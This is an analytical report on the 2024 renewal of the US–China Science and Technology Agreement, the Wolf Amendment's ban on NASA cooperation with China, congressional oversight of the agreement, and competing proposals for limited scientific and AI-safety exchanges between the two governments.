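The largest change is in scope. The 1979 agreement covered agriculture, energy, space, health, environment, earth sciences and engineering, plus any other subjects both governments agreed to add. It also committed them to "encourage and facilitate" contacts between universities and other bodies. The new text covers only work between governments and only the hard sciences, according to Seligsohn and Scott Kennedy in *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They report that people had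 understood earlier versions to include the social sciences and humanities.

The State Department calls what remains "basic research". The term usually means work that aims to understand something rather than to produce a useful application, but the department's examples are more practical, such as tsunami warnings, influenza data, air-quality monitoring and pest management. Officials seem to have meant science that serves the public and has little military or commercial value. This category is reasonable, but its boundaries are much less clear than those of basic research in the usual sense.

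Mark Cohen, a lawyer who specializes in Chinese intellectual property and writes the blog China IPR, thinks dropping private participants was a mistake. Companies and universities are often more exposed than government agencies when relations are bad, and the renewal no longer protects their activities. The CSIS analysis is less critical, suggesting that American negotiators may have wanted to limit the agreement to activities the two governments control, or to appease domestic critics who oppose society-wide cooperation. It proposes that universities publicly adopt the agreement's principles for their own work with China, although a voluntary declaration by an American university would not bind a Chinese ministry.

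The two governments had never fully agreed on what the old agreement covered. The United States thought it governed only the US government's own work, while China saw it as support for scientific cooperation in general. The 1979 wording fits China's view better because it names universities.

Chinese commentators did not deny that the new version was narrower. Xiao He, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said it focused on basic science between the two governments, according to Yicai Global's *China, US Renew Science Pact for Another Five Years*. Lan (2024) also reported a reduced scope in *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed*, an article for the state magazine Beijing Review. But official comment still gave the agreement a broad political meaning. In *To ensure that China-U.S. sci-tech cooperation truly benefits both countries and world*, an article in the Communist Party's newspaper,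 People's Daily, Zhang (2024) claimed that the agreement had a significance "beyond the realm of technology". The foreign ministry, in a statement on the Chinese government's website, gov.cn, presented the extension as carrying out a consensus between the two countries' leaders. A Chinese university president might therefore still take the renewal as a sign that working with Americans is politically safe, even though the text no longer covers such work. Seligsohn and Kennedy think it is unclear whether the narrower scope will affect work with Chinese scientists at all.

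### Researchers, data and disputes

American negotiators wanted better protection for scientists who travel to China. The CSIS analysis quotes two provisions as the result. In the first, each government promises its "best efforts" to help the other side's personnel and equipment enter and leave promptly, and to give access to places, institutions, data and materials. Article 7 of the 1979 agreement already made the same promise in almost identical words.

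The second provision has no counterpart in the 1979 text. Neither government "should arbitrarily detain, harass, abuse, or coercively threaten or intimidate" anyone in connection with activities under the agreement, or subject them to an exit ban, an order that stops a person from leaving the country. Seligsohn and Kennedy call this blunt, and by diplomatic standards it is. However, treaty drafters normally write "shall" to create an obligation and "should" to express an expectation. The word "arbitrarily" also leaves room for argument, because a government that detains a foreign scientist will usually say the scientist broke a law.

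The narrower scope weakens this protection further. The clause was requested out of concern for American scholars doing fieldwork in China, but it applies only to activities under the agreement, which are now government activities. A university geologist would probably benefit from it when visiting Sichuan as part of a US Geological Survey project, but would not on a privately funded trip there.

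A new annex on data calls for transparency and reciprocity, so that an agency that supplies measurements can expect comparable ones in return. It also sets up an optional way for the two governments' agencies to exchange data. American researchers had found Chinese data harder to work with since China's Data Security Law of 2021, and the annex does not remove that difficulty, because cooperation remains subject to each country's laws. According to VOA, the agreement had not made clear what protection American researchers would have if they took Chinese data out of China. On the day of the signing, a State Department official still complained of a "complete lack of transparency" in much of China's scientific work.

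The renewal also added a dispute procedure and an exit clause, but reports of the exit clause differ. Reuters described a termination clause that either side could presumably invoke if the dispute procedure failed. AFP's *Washington, Beijing renew stalled scientific cooperation agreement* (2024) mentioned an exit clause for non-compliance. VOA reported that the clause allowed either government to cancel proposed projects in cases of "bad faith action". Cancelling one project is a much milder penalty than ending the agreement, and so a more credible threat. The 1979 text had neither a dispute procedure nor a way to withdraw early, so a dissatisfied government could only wait for the agreement to expire or refuse to approve new work.

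### Intellectual property and Cohen's objections

The rules on intellectual property mostly date from 2018 and were a response to a conflict between the science agreement and a Chinese regulation on technology imports and exports. Suppose an American laboratory licensed a battery design to a Chinese institute as part of a joint project, and the institute improved it. Under the agreement, the two sides were supposed to share the rights fairly. Under the regulation, the improvement belonged to the institute because the institute had made it, and the laboratory was liable if the original design infringed someone else's patent. Cohen explains that the regulation ranked higher in Chinese law because the State Council, China's cabinet, had issued it, while a ministry had negotiated the agreement.

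The 2018 annex tried to avoid the problem by encouraging the parties to negotiate who would own joint inventions and allowing visiting researchers to settle the rights to their own inventions. The excerpt in the USC US-China Institute's *Intellectual Property Amendment to U.S.-China Science and Technology Protocol* also contains a direct promise that neither country's rules on licensing foreign technology "shall" impede the agreed division of rights. Cohen's verdict that the annex "side-stepped" the regulation is therefore slightly harsh, though a ministry's promise could not repeal a State Council regulation. The United States brought a case at the World Trade Organization in March 2018, and China revised the regulation a year later.

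Cohen fears that a translation problem could bring the old rules back. The English text makes cooperative activities subject to each country's "laws and regulations". The Chinese text translates "regulations" as *guīdìng* (规定), a term for rules that rank below State Council regulations and do not bind the courts. Cohen therefore thinks a Chinese ministry could use a minor rule to override the agreement's terms on ownership and liability.

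The mismatch seems to pose only a modest danger, because China would first have to issue such a rule, and the same sentence requires activities to be "consistent with each Party's international obligations". Those obligations include the trade rules on which Washington based its 2018 case. The 1979 version of the sentence lacks this phrase, so the drafters added the safeguard at some later point, along with the loose translation.

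A more practical objection is that the renewal does not require the governments to tell each other about intellectual property, particularly patents, that results from joint work. An American agency can agree on a fair division of rights and still not know that its Chinese partner has filed a patent on the results. Cohen had also wanted China to stop accepting anonymous patent applications, which make it easier to turn a stolen trade secret into a patent. He objected, too, to a 1986 Chinese rule that in some circumstances requires Chinese scholars abroad to tell their embassy about inventions they might patent. The negotiators addressed neither issue. Cohen nevertheless prefers the agreement, "a narrow and weak bridge", to having no framework.

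### Where the technology exclusion sits

The State Department said in December 2024 that the agreement "does not facilitate the development of critical and emerging technologies". These include technologies related to AI and quantum computing, according to *US updates a science and technology pact with China*, an Associated Press story published by ABC News. McKenzie's brief makes the slightly stronger claim that the agreement "explicitly excludes" such work, but it attributes this to the State Department and was published three days after the signing, months before the text was public.

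Specialists who wrote after the text came out do not describe an explicit exclusion of AI. The CSIS analysis lists three key changes: the narrower scope, the protection of researchers and the data annex. A clause excluding AI would surely have belonged on that list. Seligsohn and Kennedy name AI first among the fields in which cooperation with China would speed up American progress, and do not say that the agreement excludes it. Cohen comes closer, writing that the new scope is meant to avoid collaboration on sensitive technologies and to have the US government clear technological projects in advance. This may reflect general wording in the protocol, but Cohen does not quote a clause that names AI or any other technology.

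The exclusion therefore most likely comes from American policy rather than from a list in the treaty. The text limits cooperation to basic research between governments, and American officials decide, project by project, what falls within that limit. They say publicly that critical and emerging technologies fall outside it.

If so, China has not promised to keep AI out of the agreement. A Chinese ministry could propose a joint study of the mathematics of machine learning without breaking any term, and the American side would turn it down. Because the exclusion would be US policy rather than a treaty clause, a later administration could tighten, relax or abandon it without reopening negotiations with Beijing. If an administration relaxed it, a critic in Congress could not point to an article that had been violated.

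Agencies also have less guidance than an explicit clause would give them. Suppose the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and a Chinese institute want to improve tsunami warnings, and the best method uses a neural network. The State Department gives tsunami warnings as an example of permitted work, but a neural network is a form of AI. Reviewers might approve the project, reject it, or allow the two sides to share ocean data but not code. The department's statement does not make clear which they should do, because a project can use a technology without developing it. The same ambiguity arises when officials test an AI model.

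A subject is not forbidden just because it falls outside the agreement. For example, the 2024 renewal dropped cooperation between universities, but an American chemist may still write a paper with a colleague in Shanghai, subject to export controls and the terms of any grant. The chemist no longer has the agreement's help with travel, ownership and disputes. Similarly, an agency could not rely on the agreement to discuss AI with Chinese officials, but it could use its ordinary legal powers or negotiate a separate arrangement if no other law prevented it.

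Including a field in the agreement also does not guarantee that cooperation in that field is allowed. Space was one of the seven fields that Carter and Deng approved in 1979, but the Wolf Amendment still restricted NASA's work with China in 2011.

### Review inside the US government

How much the renewal permits in practice depends on an internal review. An agency such as NOAA, the Department of Energy or the Agriculture Department first proposes a project or data exchange, and the State Department weighs the benefits against the risks. A wider group of agencies then reviews the proposal in a process led by the White House, and work can begin once they have cleared it. According to a State Department spokesperson cited in Han and Razdan's *Seminal US-China science pact renewed for 5 years with 'guardrails'*, the stricter review applied to existing cooperation as well as new proposals.

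This test is more flexible than the Wolf Amendment's "no risk" standard because reviewers under the STA may accept a small risk for a large benefit. Officials described no required consultation with the FBI and no 30-day notice to Congress, so lawmakers would have to ask what the executive branch had approved.

The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to the State Department in April 2026, asserting that agencies had no duty to tell the department about agreements they made under the STA and that no central system tracked them. The department replied on 14 May that a tracking mechanism did exist, but that each agency decided which of its agreements to report. The committee pointed out that an agency could leave out an agreement it wrongly considered insignificant (*Comer, Timmons Further Investigate National Security Risks in Science and Technology Research*, 2026).

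That reply is hard to reconcile with the account officials gave in December 2024. If the State Department analyzes every proposal, it should already know about every new agreement. The gaps may be confined to older agreements, some of which date back decades. The review may also cover only what agencies choose to submit, which would make it much weaker than the officials' account suggested.

The committee's complaint also does not mention that the defense act of 2002 directed the State Department to track all protocols with China. The same act required reports to Congress on the STA until 2016. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress repealed the reporting provision. The tracking duty therefore seems to have survived, and the department may have neglected it.

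In June 2026, the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked GAO to determine how many agreements agencies have with China, what kind they are, and how agencies approve them. It also asked the State Department's inspector general what staff and money a mandatory reporting system would need. Both requests cover the period since 31 January 1979, when Carter and Deng signed the original science agreement.

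### The agreement since December 2024

Current and former staff told McKenzie (2025), in *State Department Poised to Close S&T Cooperation Office*, that the State Department planned in spring 2025 to eliminate its Office of Science and Technology Cooperation in a wider reorganization. The office negotiated and oversaw American science agreements around the world. Losing it would be a particular problem for the renewed STA, whose safeguards depend on the department's ability to judge proposals from other agencies. Cohen suggested replacing it with a joint office of the State Department, OSTP and the US Patent and Trademark Office, which could draft model agreements and check what they achieved.

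There is little public evidence that the renewal has led to new projects. It is an umbrella agreement without a budget, so it cannot make up for funding cuts or restrictions imposed elsewhere. Writing in 2025, after the text came out, Seligsohn and Kennedy found that cooperation between the two governments remained "highly constrained" and did not expect this to change soon. They blamed the agreement's narrower scope, expanded export controls in both countries, and cuts to the US research budget. They also blamed the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, which had barred its grant recipients from sharing the money with collaborators abroad.

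The Trump administration had not ended the agreement by mid-2026, even though Marco Rubio, an outspoken opponent of renewal as a senator, became Secretary of State in January 2025 and took charge of the department that manages it. In its letters, the House committee calls agreements with adversaries an acute risk, but it asks for better monitoring, not withdrawal. Opponents have little to lose from keeping the STA while few projects take place under it, and ending it would mean a quarrel with Beijing over an agreement that Chinese officials value as a symbol.

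Unless one side withdraws, the agreement will run until late August 2029. The next US president takes office that January and will have about seven months to decide whether to renew it. The governments missed the deadline in both 2023 and 2024, so another short extension or lapse would not be surprising.

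## The arguments for a ban, for a limited agreement, and for neither

Hardly anyone in this debate wants complete openness or a complete break. Defenders of the Wolf Amendment accept that some contact with China is useful, and defenders of the science agreement accept that some subjects should stay closed. They disagree about whether contact or restriction should be the default, and about who should have to justify exceptions. A few writers on AI avoid the choice by proposing official talks about a short list of dangers, without a standing science agreement.

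### Civilian partners and the Chinese military

The first argument for a ban is that American scientists on a joint space project with China would be cooperating with its military, even if the project itself was civilian. In the debate that Hart and colleagues published, Dean Cheng argues that the China National Space Administration is not really NASA's counterpart, although China presents it as one. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) staffs China's space facilities and has a large role in managing its space programs. The senior officer who leads the office for human spaceflight also heads the PLA's Equipment Development Department. The PLA also hacks the US government and American companies, and Cheng thinks anyone who wants to lift the ban should explain how NASA would protect its data from the PLA.

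The House Select Committee on China applies similar reasoning well beyond space. In *Research Security for America's Future in Space*, it relies on "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of making civilian research and industry serve military needs. If the policy works as the committee describes, sorting projects into safe and unsafe ones will not achieve much. A reviewer can check a project's subject but cannot know what a Chinese laboratory will do with the results five years later, and a ban removes the need to predict it.

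Hart does not address the PLA's role, even in a rebuttal written after reading Cheng's essay. Hart implies elsewhere that export controls and NASA's security staff already keep sensitive technology from any Chinese partner, military or civilian. But Cheng makes specific claims about who runs Chinese spaceflight, and leaving them unanswered weakens the case for repeal.

Cheng's argument is less convincing outside space, because the PLA may not have the same hold on weather forecasting or medicine. Cheng even cites contacts between American and Chinese weather agencies as evidence that the Wolf Amendment leaves enough room for cooperation. The committee's version is too broad, because it covers every field and so would count against sharing influenza data, which the State Department gives as an example of worthwhile cooperation.

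### Whether cooperation improves relations

Cheng also thinks American officials expect too much from contact. The two countries already have the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement and the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which aim to prevent accidents, but Chinese crews have continued to behave dangerously. China keeps even its total spending on space secret, and Cheng calls the hope that cooperation will make it more open "the ultimate of hope over experience". When the science agreement was renewed, Miles Yu, a former State Department policymaker, told The Washington Times (2024) that engagement had made China "the leading tormentor of its enabler, the United States".

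Hart replies that Cheng ignores America's interest in a better relationship, which every administration of the past 15 years has pursued. Hart's best example is rescuing astronauts. Both countries have promised by treaty to help astronauts in distress, but a Chinese crew could not supply oxygen to an American without the right connector and pressure setting. Engineers would have to work out those details long before an emergency.

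The Select Committee objects that people who fear misunderstandings assume China deals openly and gives as much as it takes. This is a fair objection to the hope that friendships between scientists will change the Chinese government, but a weak one to Hart's example, because both crews would need the same information and either side could test whether a connector fits.

Cheng calls space cooperation a "lagging indicator," arguing that governments work together after tensions have eased and that the work does not ease them. Russia joined the International Space Station only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Hart answers with the Apollo–Soyuz mission of 1975, when American and Soviet crews docked in orbit during the Cold War.

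The history mostly supports Cheng. American and Soviet leaders agreed on Apollo–Soyuz at the Moscow summit of May 1972, where they also signed the first treaty limits on nuclear missile forces, so a thaw was already under way. Carter and Deng likewise signed the US–China science agreement weeks after their countries established diplomatic relations. But a ban can still do harm, because officials need some way to use a political opening when it comes, and the Wolf Amendment makes NASA start with a certification and a 30-day wait.

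Hart also accepts part of Cheng's point, opposing immediate repeal because it would look like a concession to Beijing. Under Hart's plan, the two governments would first agree on something small, such as in-space rescue, an exchange of data from scientific missions or standards for equipment on the Moon, and Congress would repeal the amendment only after that. NASA would need a certification to join those first talks, so the plan depends on a procedure that Hart dismisses as useless bureaucracy.

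Both writers accept that no American policy could have stopped China from becoming a space power. Hart counts this against the amendment, along with its failure to improve human rights in China. Cheng considers this test unfair, since the United States still has sanctions dating from the Tiananmen massacre of 1989 and few people want to lift them. The comparison is reasonable, but it means the ban's practical value has to come from protecting American knowledge, not from changing Chinese policy.

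### Who should judge the exceptions

Wolf sees the amendment as a decision by Congress about money that Congress provides. In the foreword to the committee's report, Wolf accepts that open research has strengthened the United States but adds that "openness does not mean the absence of rules". A practical argument for outside control is that an agency that wants a project to go ahead, or a White House that wants a successful summit, may not be the best judge of the project's dangers.

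Hart calls the procedure micromanagement. The FBI has no particular expertise in space technology, and the review leaves out several organizations the government relies on to manage relations with China and judge security risks. Members of Congress can also use a proposed project against NASA when they set its budget, so the agency's leaders tend not to propose any. Hart exaggerates in calling each joint activity "literally an act of Congress", since a certification needs no vote. Adding the missing experts could fix a poorly designed review, and Cheng's side could accept that without giving up congressional control.

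Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee, has raised the same issue of control over the science agreement. Just before the 2024 renewal, Moolenaar, Barr and colleagues (2024) complained to the Secretary of State that the administration was ignoring a bill the House had passed. The bill would have required advance notice to Congress, explicit human rights protections and restrictions on dual-use research. The lawmakers added that if officials were confident in the new terms, they should have no trouble defending them to the incoming administration.

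Supporters can reply that the agreement is not a partisan project, since the first Trump administration renewed it for five years in 2018 (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). That renewal is good evidence against the view that no Republican government would accept such an agreement, but it is not a reason for an administration with five weeks left to settle the terms for the next five years.

The lawmakers expected no new safeguards in the renewed agreement, which was not yet public. They were partly wrong, because the renewal includes a clause against arbitrary detention, and officials said it strengthened protection for intellectual property. However, Seligsohn and Kennedy's list of the main changes includes neither a general human rights condition nor an explicit restriction on dual-use research, so the House bill would probably have required more than the renewal did.

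Moolenaar and five colleagues had also attacked the agreement in a June 2024 letter, calling it "a vector" for giving China access to dual-use research (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar, Colleagues Demand Admin Show Congress the Data on Tech Transfer*, 2024). They asked the US Patent and Trademark Office how many patents since 2010 had both US government funding and an inventor living in China, and whether those inventors had military links. The Biden administration maintained that the agreement had not led to any transfer of dual-use technology.

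The patent figures could not have settled this dispute, because an American university can use a federal grant to work with a Chinese inventor without relying on the STA. Even a high count would not prove that the agreement was responsible. The request also suggests that the lawmakers did not yet know the scale of the problem. Andy Barr, who sponsored the House bill, nevertheless blamed the agreement for "the greatest outpouring of American scientific and technology expertise in history", according to Semafor's *Landmark US-China science pact renewed in rare bright spot for relations*.

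### A ban for every agency

If civilian and military research in China are inseparable, there is little reason to restrict only NASA and OSTP. In May 2026, the White House budget office proposed a broader restriction, a grants rule that the law firm Dorsey & Whitney describes as an expansion of the Wolf Amendment to all federal awards. The rule would cover travel, technical assistance and some indirect costs as well as research.

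Two arguments for the Wolf Amendment do not support the grant rule proposed by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2026). The Select Committee defends the amendment as "targeted" because it leaves multilateral work alone, but the proposed rule would restrict that work too. The other argument, for congressional control, counts against the proposal. Congress re-enacts the Wolf Amendment each year and receives every certification, but the new rule would not need its approval, according to a Washington Post report summarized by Global Times. Under the proposal, future changes to OMB's grant rules would also bind agencies without a separate rule from each agency. Congress has only delayed the plan. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), OMB may finalize the rule after 11 December 2026.

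Many scientists think such a rule would mostly hurt the United States. In *How Trump’s “America First” Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out*, Song (2026) interviewed a physicist who helped discover the Higgs boson, a fundamental particle that an international team detected in 2012. The physicist explained how the rule would have stifled American participation in that work. Tobin Smith of the Association of American Universities told the Post that some members of Congress still think the United States has "a monopoly on knowledge", as in the Cold War, although it no longer leads in many fields. If Smith is right, a ban also keeps valuable knowledge out of the United States.

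### What Americans can learn from contact

Supporters of a limited agreement emphasize how far Chinese science has advanced. In the CSIS analysis, Seligsohn and Kennedy describe China as a scientific peer that trains more PhDs in science and engineering than the United States does. In the past, China may have been useful to Americans as a source of students or a site for particular studies, but each country now learns from the other. Seligsohn and Kennedy also think cooperation gives Washington a better understanding of Chinese science, which would help it raise its concerns.

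Simon and Wagner go further in *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* (2025), a paper for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favors diplomacy over military force. They argue that joint work provides unclassified, first-hand knowledge of China's technical abilities. They believe this often works better than intelligence collection, because scientists in regular contact notice new methods and movements of talented people early. In materials science, they write, even projects that led to no American product taught Americans what Chinese laboratories could do. They warn that without such contact, the United States risks "technological surprise", an unexpected Chinese breakthrough that catches its companies unprepared.

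The comparison with intelligence collection is hard to test, because outsiders do not know what the agencies had already learned. Simon and Wagner also acknowledge that visibility works in both directions. A Chinese scientist in an American laboratory can notice new methods too, which is what defenders of the ban worry about. The argument for visibility is therefore strongest in fields where China is level or ahead, and weakest where the United States has a large lead to protect.

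Another objection, made by the Select Committee, is that Beijing tightly restricts access to its space programs while benefiting from Western openness. Simon and Wagner propose setting measurable terms for access instead of relying on goodwill. Each project agreement would specify how many days Americans spend on site, how much instrument time they get and how large a dataset they receive. A lasting imbalance would pause the project automatically.

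A Chinese partner could still offer generous access to an unimportant instrument. Simon and Wagner anticipate this and propose annual reviews of how useful the access was. These reviews would help, although the American reviewers would not always know what else the Chinese laboratory had.

### Protections that depend on an agreement

A government that wants better treatment for its scientists needs a promise from the other government. The Wolf Amendment cannot produce one because it binds only Americans. The renewed STA has clauses on detention, access, data and disputes. Roger Pielke, a policy scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, said in a 2024 review that the agreement's existence was "much more important than the exact particulars". The Washington Times article quotes this alongside Yu's criticism.

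Marco Rubio, then a senator, thought it "a horrible idea" to make any such agreement with a Communist government that spies on the United States and steals its intellectual property. The Washington Times supports this side with a 2018 White House estimate that Chinese technology theft costs American companies $225 billion to $600 billion a year. That estimate covers theft in general and does not show how much technology, if any, leaks through agreed government projects. Even if the estimate shows that Beijing cannot be trusted, a government has more reason to want written terms with an untrustworthy partner than with a friendly one.

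Supporters of the 2024 agreement disagree about how strong its terms are. Simon and Wagner write that the text requires reciprocity and binding dispute resolution. They conclude that an American scientist who is denied equal access can now refuse the project on the basis of a formal agreement. Seligsohn and Kennedy write that agencies may choose whether to exchange government data, and they quote a promise of "best efforts" on access. Their more cautious account seems safer. Even if it is right, the State Department can cite the text when a scientist cannot leave China, which it could not do under a ban.

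### "Smart openness"

Simon and Wagner call their proposal "smart openness". It builds on the renewed STA and extends similar rules to universities, which the agreement no longer covers. Its central idea is to decide by subject, using three published lists that agencies would revise every year.

| | Green list | Amber list | Red list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Permit by default | Permit with safeguards | Prohibit |
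| Decision | Automatic approval | Review by an expert panel | Rejection |
| General examples | Seismology, hydrology, climate observation | Advanced composites, dual-use robotics | Hypersonics, advanced cryptography |
| AI examples | AI ethics | General optimization algorithms, some machine learning for autonomous vehicles | Software for selecting military targets |

Suppose an American university wanted to study an optimization algorithm with a Chinese institute. The lead researcher would enter the partners, funding, data plan and expected results in a central registry. The university would check the entry, and the funding agency would then send it to an expert panel because the subject is on the amber list. If the panel agreed, the project would receive a registry number, which the researcher would need to draw grant money. The team might have to work inside a secure computing system that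 records who uses what. Before publication, independent reviewers would have 10 to 14 days to flag sensitive details.

Under the Wolf Amendment, by contrast, the rules depend first on whether the partner institution is Chinese, so research on moon rocks faces the same "no risk" test as research on rocket engines. Simon and Wagner think clear lists would also reduce the general suspicion that discourages researchers from lawful work. Annual reviews could move a subject to a less restrictive list as well as a stricter one.

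They answer the objection that expert panels would slow science down by arguing that fixed deadlines would be quicker than the current mix of arbitrary delays and unclear rules. Critics might also fear that university security offices would intimidate researchers. They reply that universities already do this work haphazardly, and that trained staff could tell nervous scientists what is allowed. Both replies are reasonable if universities and agencies can find enough qualified people.

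Simon and Wagner's answer about secrecy is less satisfactory. They would classify the registry, because a list of every sensitive project would be valuable to foreign spies. But they also want ordinary researchers and university staff to use it, few of whom have security clearances. The registry would probably need an unclassified form for applicants and a separate classified system for reviewers.

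A list of subjects also hides differences within each subject. Seismology is on the green list because it helps people prepare for earthquakes, but governments also use it to detect underground nuclear tests. The partner matters too, since studying rock fractures with a provincial earthquake office is different from studying them with a weapons laboratory. Simon and Wagner partly deal with this by linking their lists to export rules and the US Entity List, so in practice their system would screen partners as well as subjects. This is more sensible than screening subjects alone, but more complicated than sorting them into three colors.

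The lists do not mention tests of AI models. Simon and Wagner include "responsible AI" among the fields where cooperation serves the public and the national interest, and put AI methods with possible military uses on the amber list. A test of whether a model helps with weapons could fit either description.

### Whether the Wolf Amendment is redundant

Hart argues that the ban duplicates protections the government already has. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations control the most sensitive military technology, and the Export Administration Regulations cover dual-use goods and technology. Nearly every space system falls under one of them. Hart adds that the government's list of critical and emerging technologies is "at the heart" of the science agreement and identifies what agencies must exclude from their agreements with Chinese organizations.

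The claim about the list goes too far, because the exclusion appears to be an American policy that can be changed, not a term of the agreement. If Congress repealed the Wolf Amendment on this ground, it would be giving up a law and relying on that policy instead.

The argument from export controls is better, but the controls generally exempt published information and basic research that scientists intend to publish. An American and a Chinese astronomer can analyze data together for two years without needing an export license, and teach each other techniques that never appear in the final paper. The Select Committee is concerned about this "know-how" as well as the published results, and the Wolf Amendment covers such collaboration when NASA pays for it.

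Hart and Cheng both stress how little the amendment covers, but they draw different conclusions. Hart concludes that it does little to protect American technology, because it doesn't apply to more than $700 billion in annual trade, thousands of companies, many universities and most federal agencies. Since it also leaves out other agencies and multilateral meetings, Cheng concludes that it does little harm to cooperation. If both are right, a narrow ban would do little good and little harm, and whether to have one would depend on the particular contacts it prevents.

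### Official talks on AI alone

Some people who want contact on AI do not want a science agreement to govern it. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose a narrow official exchange in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They never mention the STA. They wrote after the May 2026 summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced plans for "a protocol" on keeping AI models away from non-state actors.

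In their proposal, technical experts from the main government agencies would meet regularly to share information, plans and research. They would first discuss AI help with cyberattacks, AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and AI errors that could damage critical infrastructure. They would cover how to test for these dangers before a model's release, including red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They would also compare ways to reduce the dangers, such as keeping a model in a secure environment. Either side could contact the other between meetings if something urgent happened.

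MacCarthy and Schonander insist that this should not be a negotiation. They adopt the idea of "parallel" actions from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in which each government adopts a safety measure for its own reasons, whether or not the other follows. In 2024, for example, Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but neither made this conditional on the other's promise. Because the governments make no bargain, neither has to verify the other's compliance or defend a concession at home.

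Others want to go further. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would probably limit China's AI development and modestly limit America's. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, suggests a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that the two governments do not yet trust each other enough, but that red lines might come later, after a period of regular exchange.

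They would also keep the most divisive subjects off the agenda: export controls on AI chips and Chinese access to the most capable American models. The experts could discuss how to secure open models, which anyone may download and modify, but American officials should not press China to stop releasing them. Some people who take a hard line on technology support this separation. McGuire, for example, wants stricter export controls but agrees that they do not rule out cooperation on AI safety.

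Cheng's objection about timing is fairly weak against this plan, because the talks would follow a political opening rather than try to create one. Cheng's doubts about Chinese openness still apply. When the two governments discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, the American side brought technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion moved to politics and trade. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that both delegations combine senior officials with experts, but the United States controls only its own delegation.

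Supporters of a formal agreement would point out that the talks have no dispute procedure or data annex for the American side to invoke if Chinese testers passed on a confidential American method. A dialogue that depends on a summit can also end when the two governments next quarrel. MacCarthy and Schonander's gradual approach partly answers these concerns, because experts who start with general methods give each other little to steal or dispute, but it becomes less adequate as they exchange more useful information.

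MacCarthy and Schonander include alignment, the effort to make a model do what its users intend, among the methods that each side could share. A defender of the ban would object that better alignment makes a model safer in many situations but also makes it a better product and a better tool for an army. MacCarthy and Schonander do not propose a body to review what American experts may disclose, so the agencies that send the experts would have to do it.

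### Multilateral channels

A final option is to meet Chinese experts only in groups that include other countries. Few people present this as a complete policy, but people on all sides see some use for it. Cheng notes that NASA officials deal with their Chinese counterparts at the United Nations and the International Astronautical Congress without breaking the law. Simon and Wagner want the United States to help write international rules on AI safety, because other countries will write them if it doesn't. MacCarthy and Schonander think their bilateral talks could eventually grow into a wider network of specialized officials.

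The multilateral route generally avoids the main ban in the Wolf Amendment, so officials don't have to ask for an exception. No American president has to present a joint program with Beijing as a success. A larger group can also compare test methods from several countries, which makes an unusual result easier to notice.

But a method that is too sensitive to show Chinese testers is still too sensitive when they are joined by British and Japanese testers, who may also be unwilling to discuss their own sensitive work there. A multilateral meeting is therefore best for discussing published methods and common terms, and much less suitable for giving an urgent warning about a specific weakness.

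China also has to be a member, and MacCarthy and Schonander regret that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes began without it. Beijing has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Participants at a recent meeting of the G7, a group of wealthy democracies, discussed an American-led coalition to shape AI rules. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep both ideas separate from the technical exchange. If each government prefers a body that it leads, direct contact may be the only practical way for an American tester to reach a Chinese counterpart.

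### Three disputed questions

Much of the disagreement is over three questions. One is whether the rules stop sensitive knowledge from leaking. Wolf and Moolenaar believe it escapes through ordinary scientific contact and that a ban can prevent this if officials enforce it. Hart believes export controls already protect what matters most. Simon and Wagner think reviewers can separate dangerous projects from harmless ones. Evidence that researchers ignore a ban would weaken Wolf and Moolenaar's position, and evidence of serious leaks from approved projects would weaken the other two.

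People also disagree about how much the United States loses by limiting scientific contact with China. Cheng expects it to lose little, because China hides what it wants to hide and would have built its space program anyway. Seligsohn and Kennedy expect the losses to grow as Chinese science improves. Some losses may be hard to see, such as discoveries that two laboratories would have made together or an accident that an earlier conversation would have prevented.

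The third question is whether AI testing can be separated from AI development. MacCarthy and Schonander's proposal depends on that separation, because they want to exchange methods for finding and reducing dangers without helping either side build more capable models. Some tests allow this. For example, a developer learns very little about how to improve a model from a count of how often it gives dangerous answers. But a detailed set of difficult programming tasks can be used both to measure a model's hacking ability and to train a model to hack better. If most useful tests are like the second example, the argument about military-civil fusion applies almost as strongly to AI testers as to rocket engineers.

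## Whether the rules kept sensitive knowledge from reaching China

### The House committee's search for violations

Both sides make claims about leaks, but few people have tried to check them. The most detailed attempt is *Research Security for America's Future in Space*, a study of the Wolf Amendment that the House Select Committee on China published in May 2026. The committee supports the amendment and wants more enforcement, so its study is not neutral. However, most of its evidence is public, and outsiders can check the individual cases.

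The inquiry began after the Stanford Review, a campus publication, drew attention in December 2025 to a 2024 article on the chemistry of planetary cores. Its authors, from Stanford and the University of Science and Technology of China, acknowledged NASA funding. In February 2026 two committee chairmen, Senator Chuck Grassley and Representative John Moolenaar, asked NASA for its records on the grant and for the number of certifications it had submitted since 2015 (U.S. Congress, 2026). They sent the FBI a similar request, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress investigates NASA over funding ‘bilateral collaboration’ with CCP*.

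Committee staff then searched Dimensions, a database of scientific publications, for similar papers. They found more than 2,000 from 2015 onward that mentioned NASA in the acknowledgments and whose authors all worked at American or Chinese institutions. Some had used only data that NASA gives away, which the amendment allows, so the staff read the acknowledgments and kept papers that cited a NASA grant or NASA funding for the work. They also left out papers with very long author lists, because those authors may never have dealt with one another. "Hundreds" of papers remained, and the committee considers each a possible violation.

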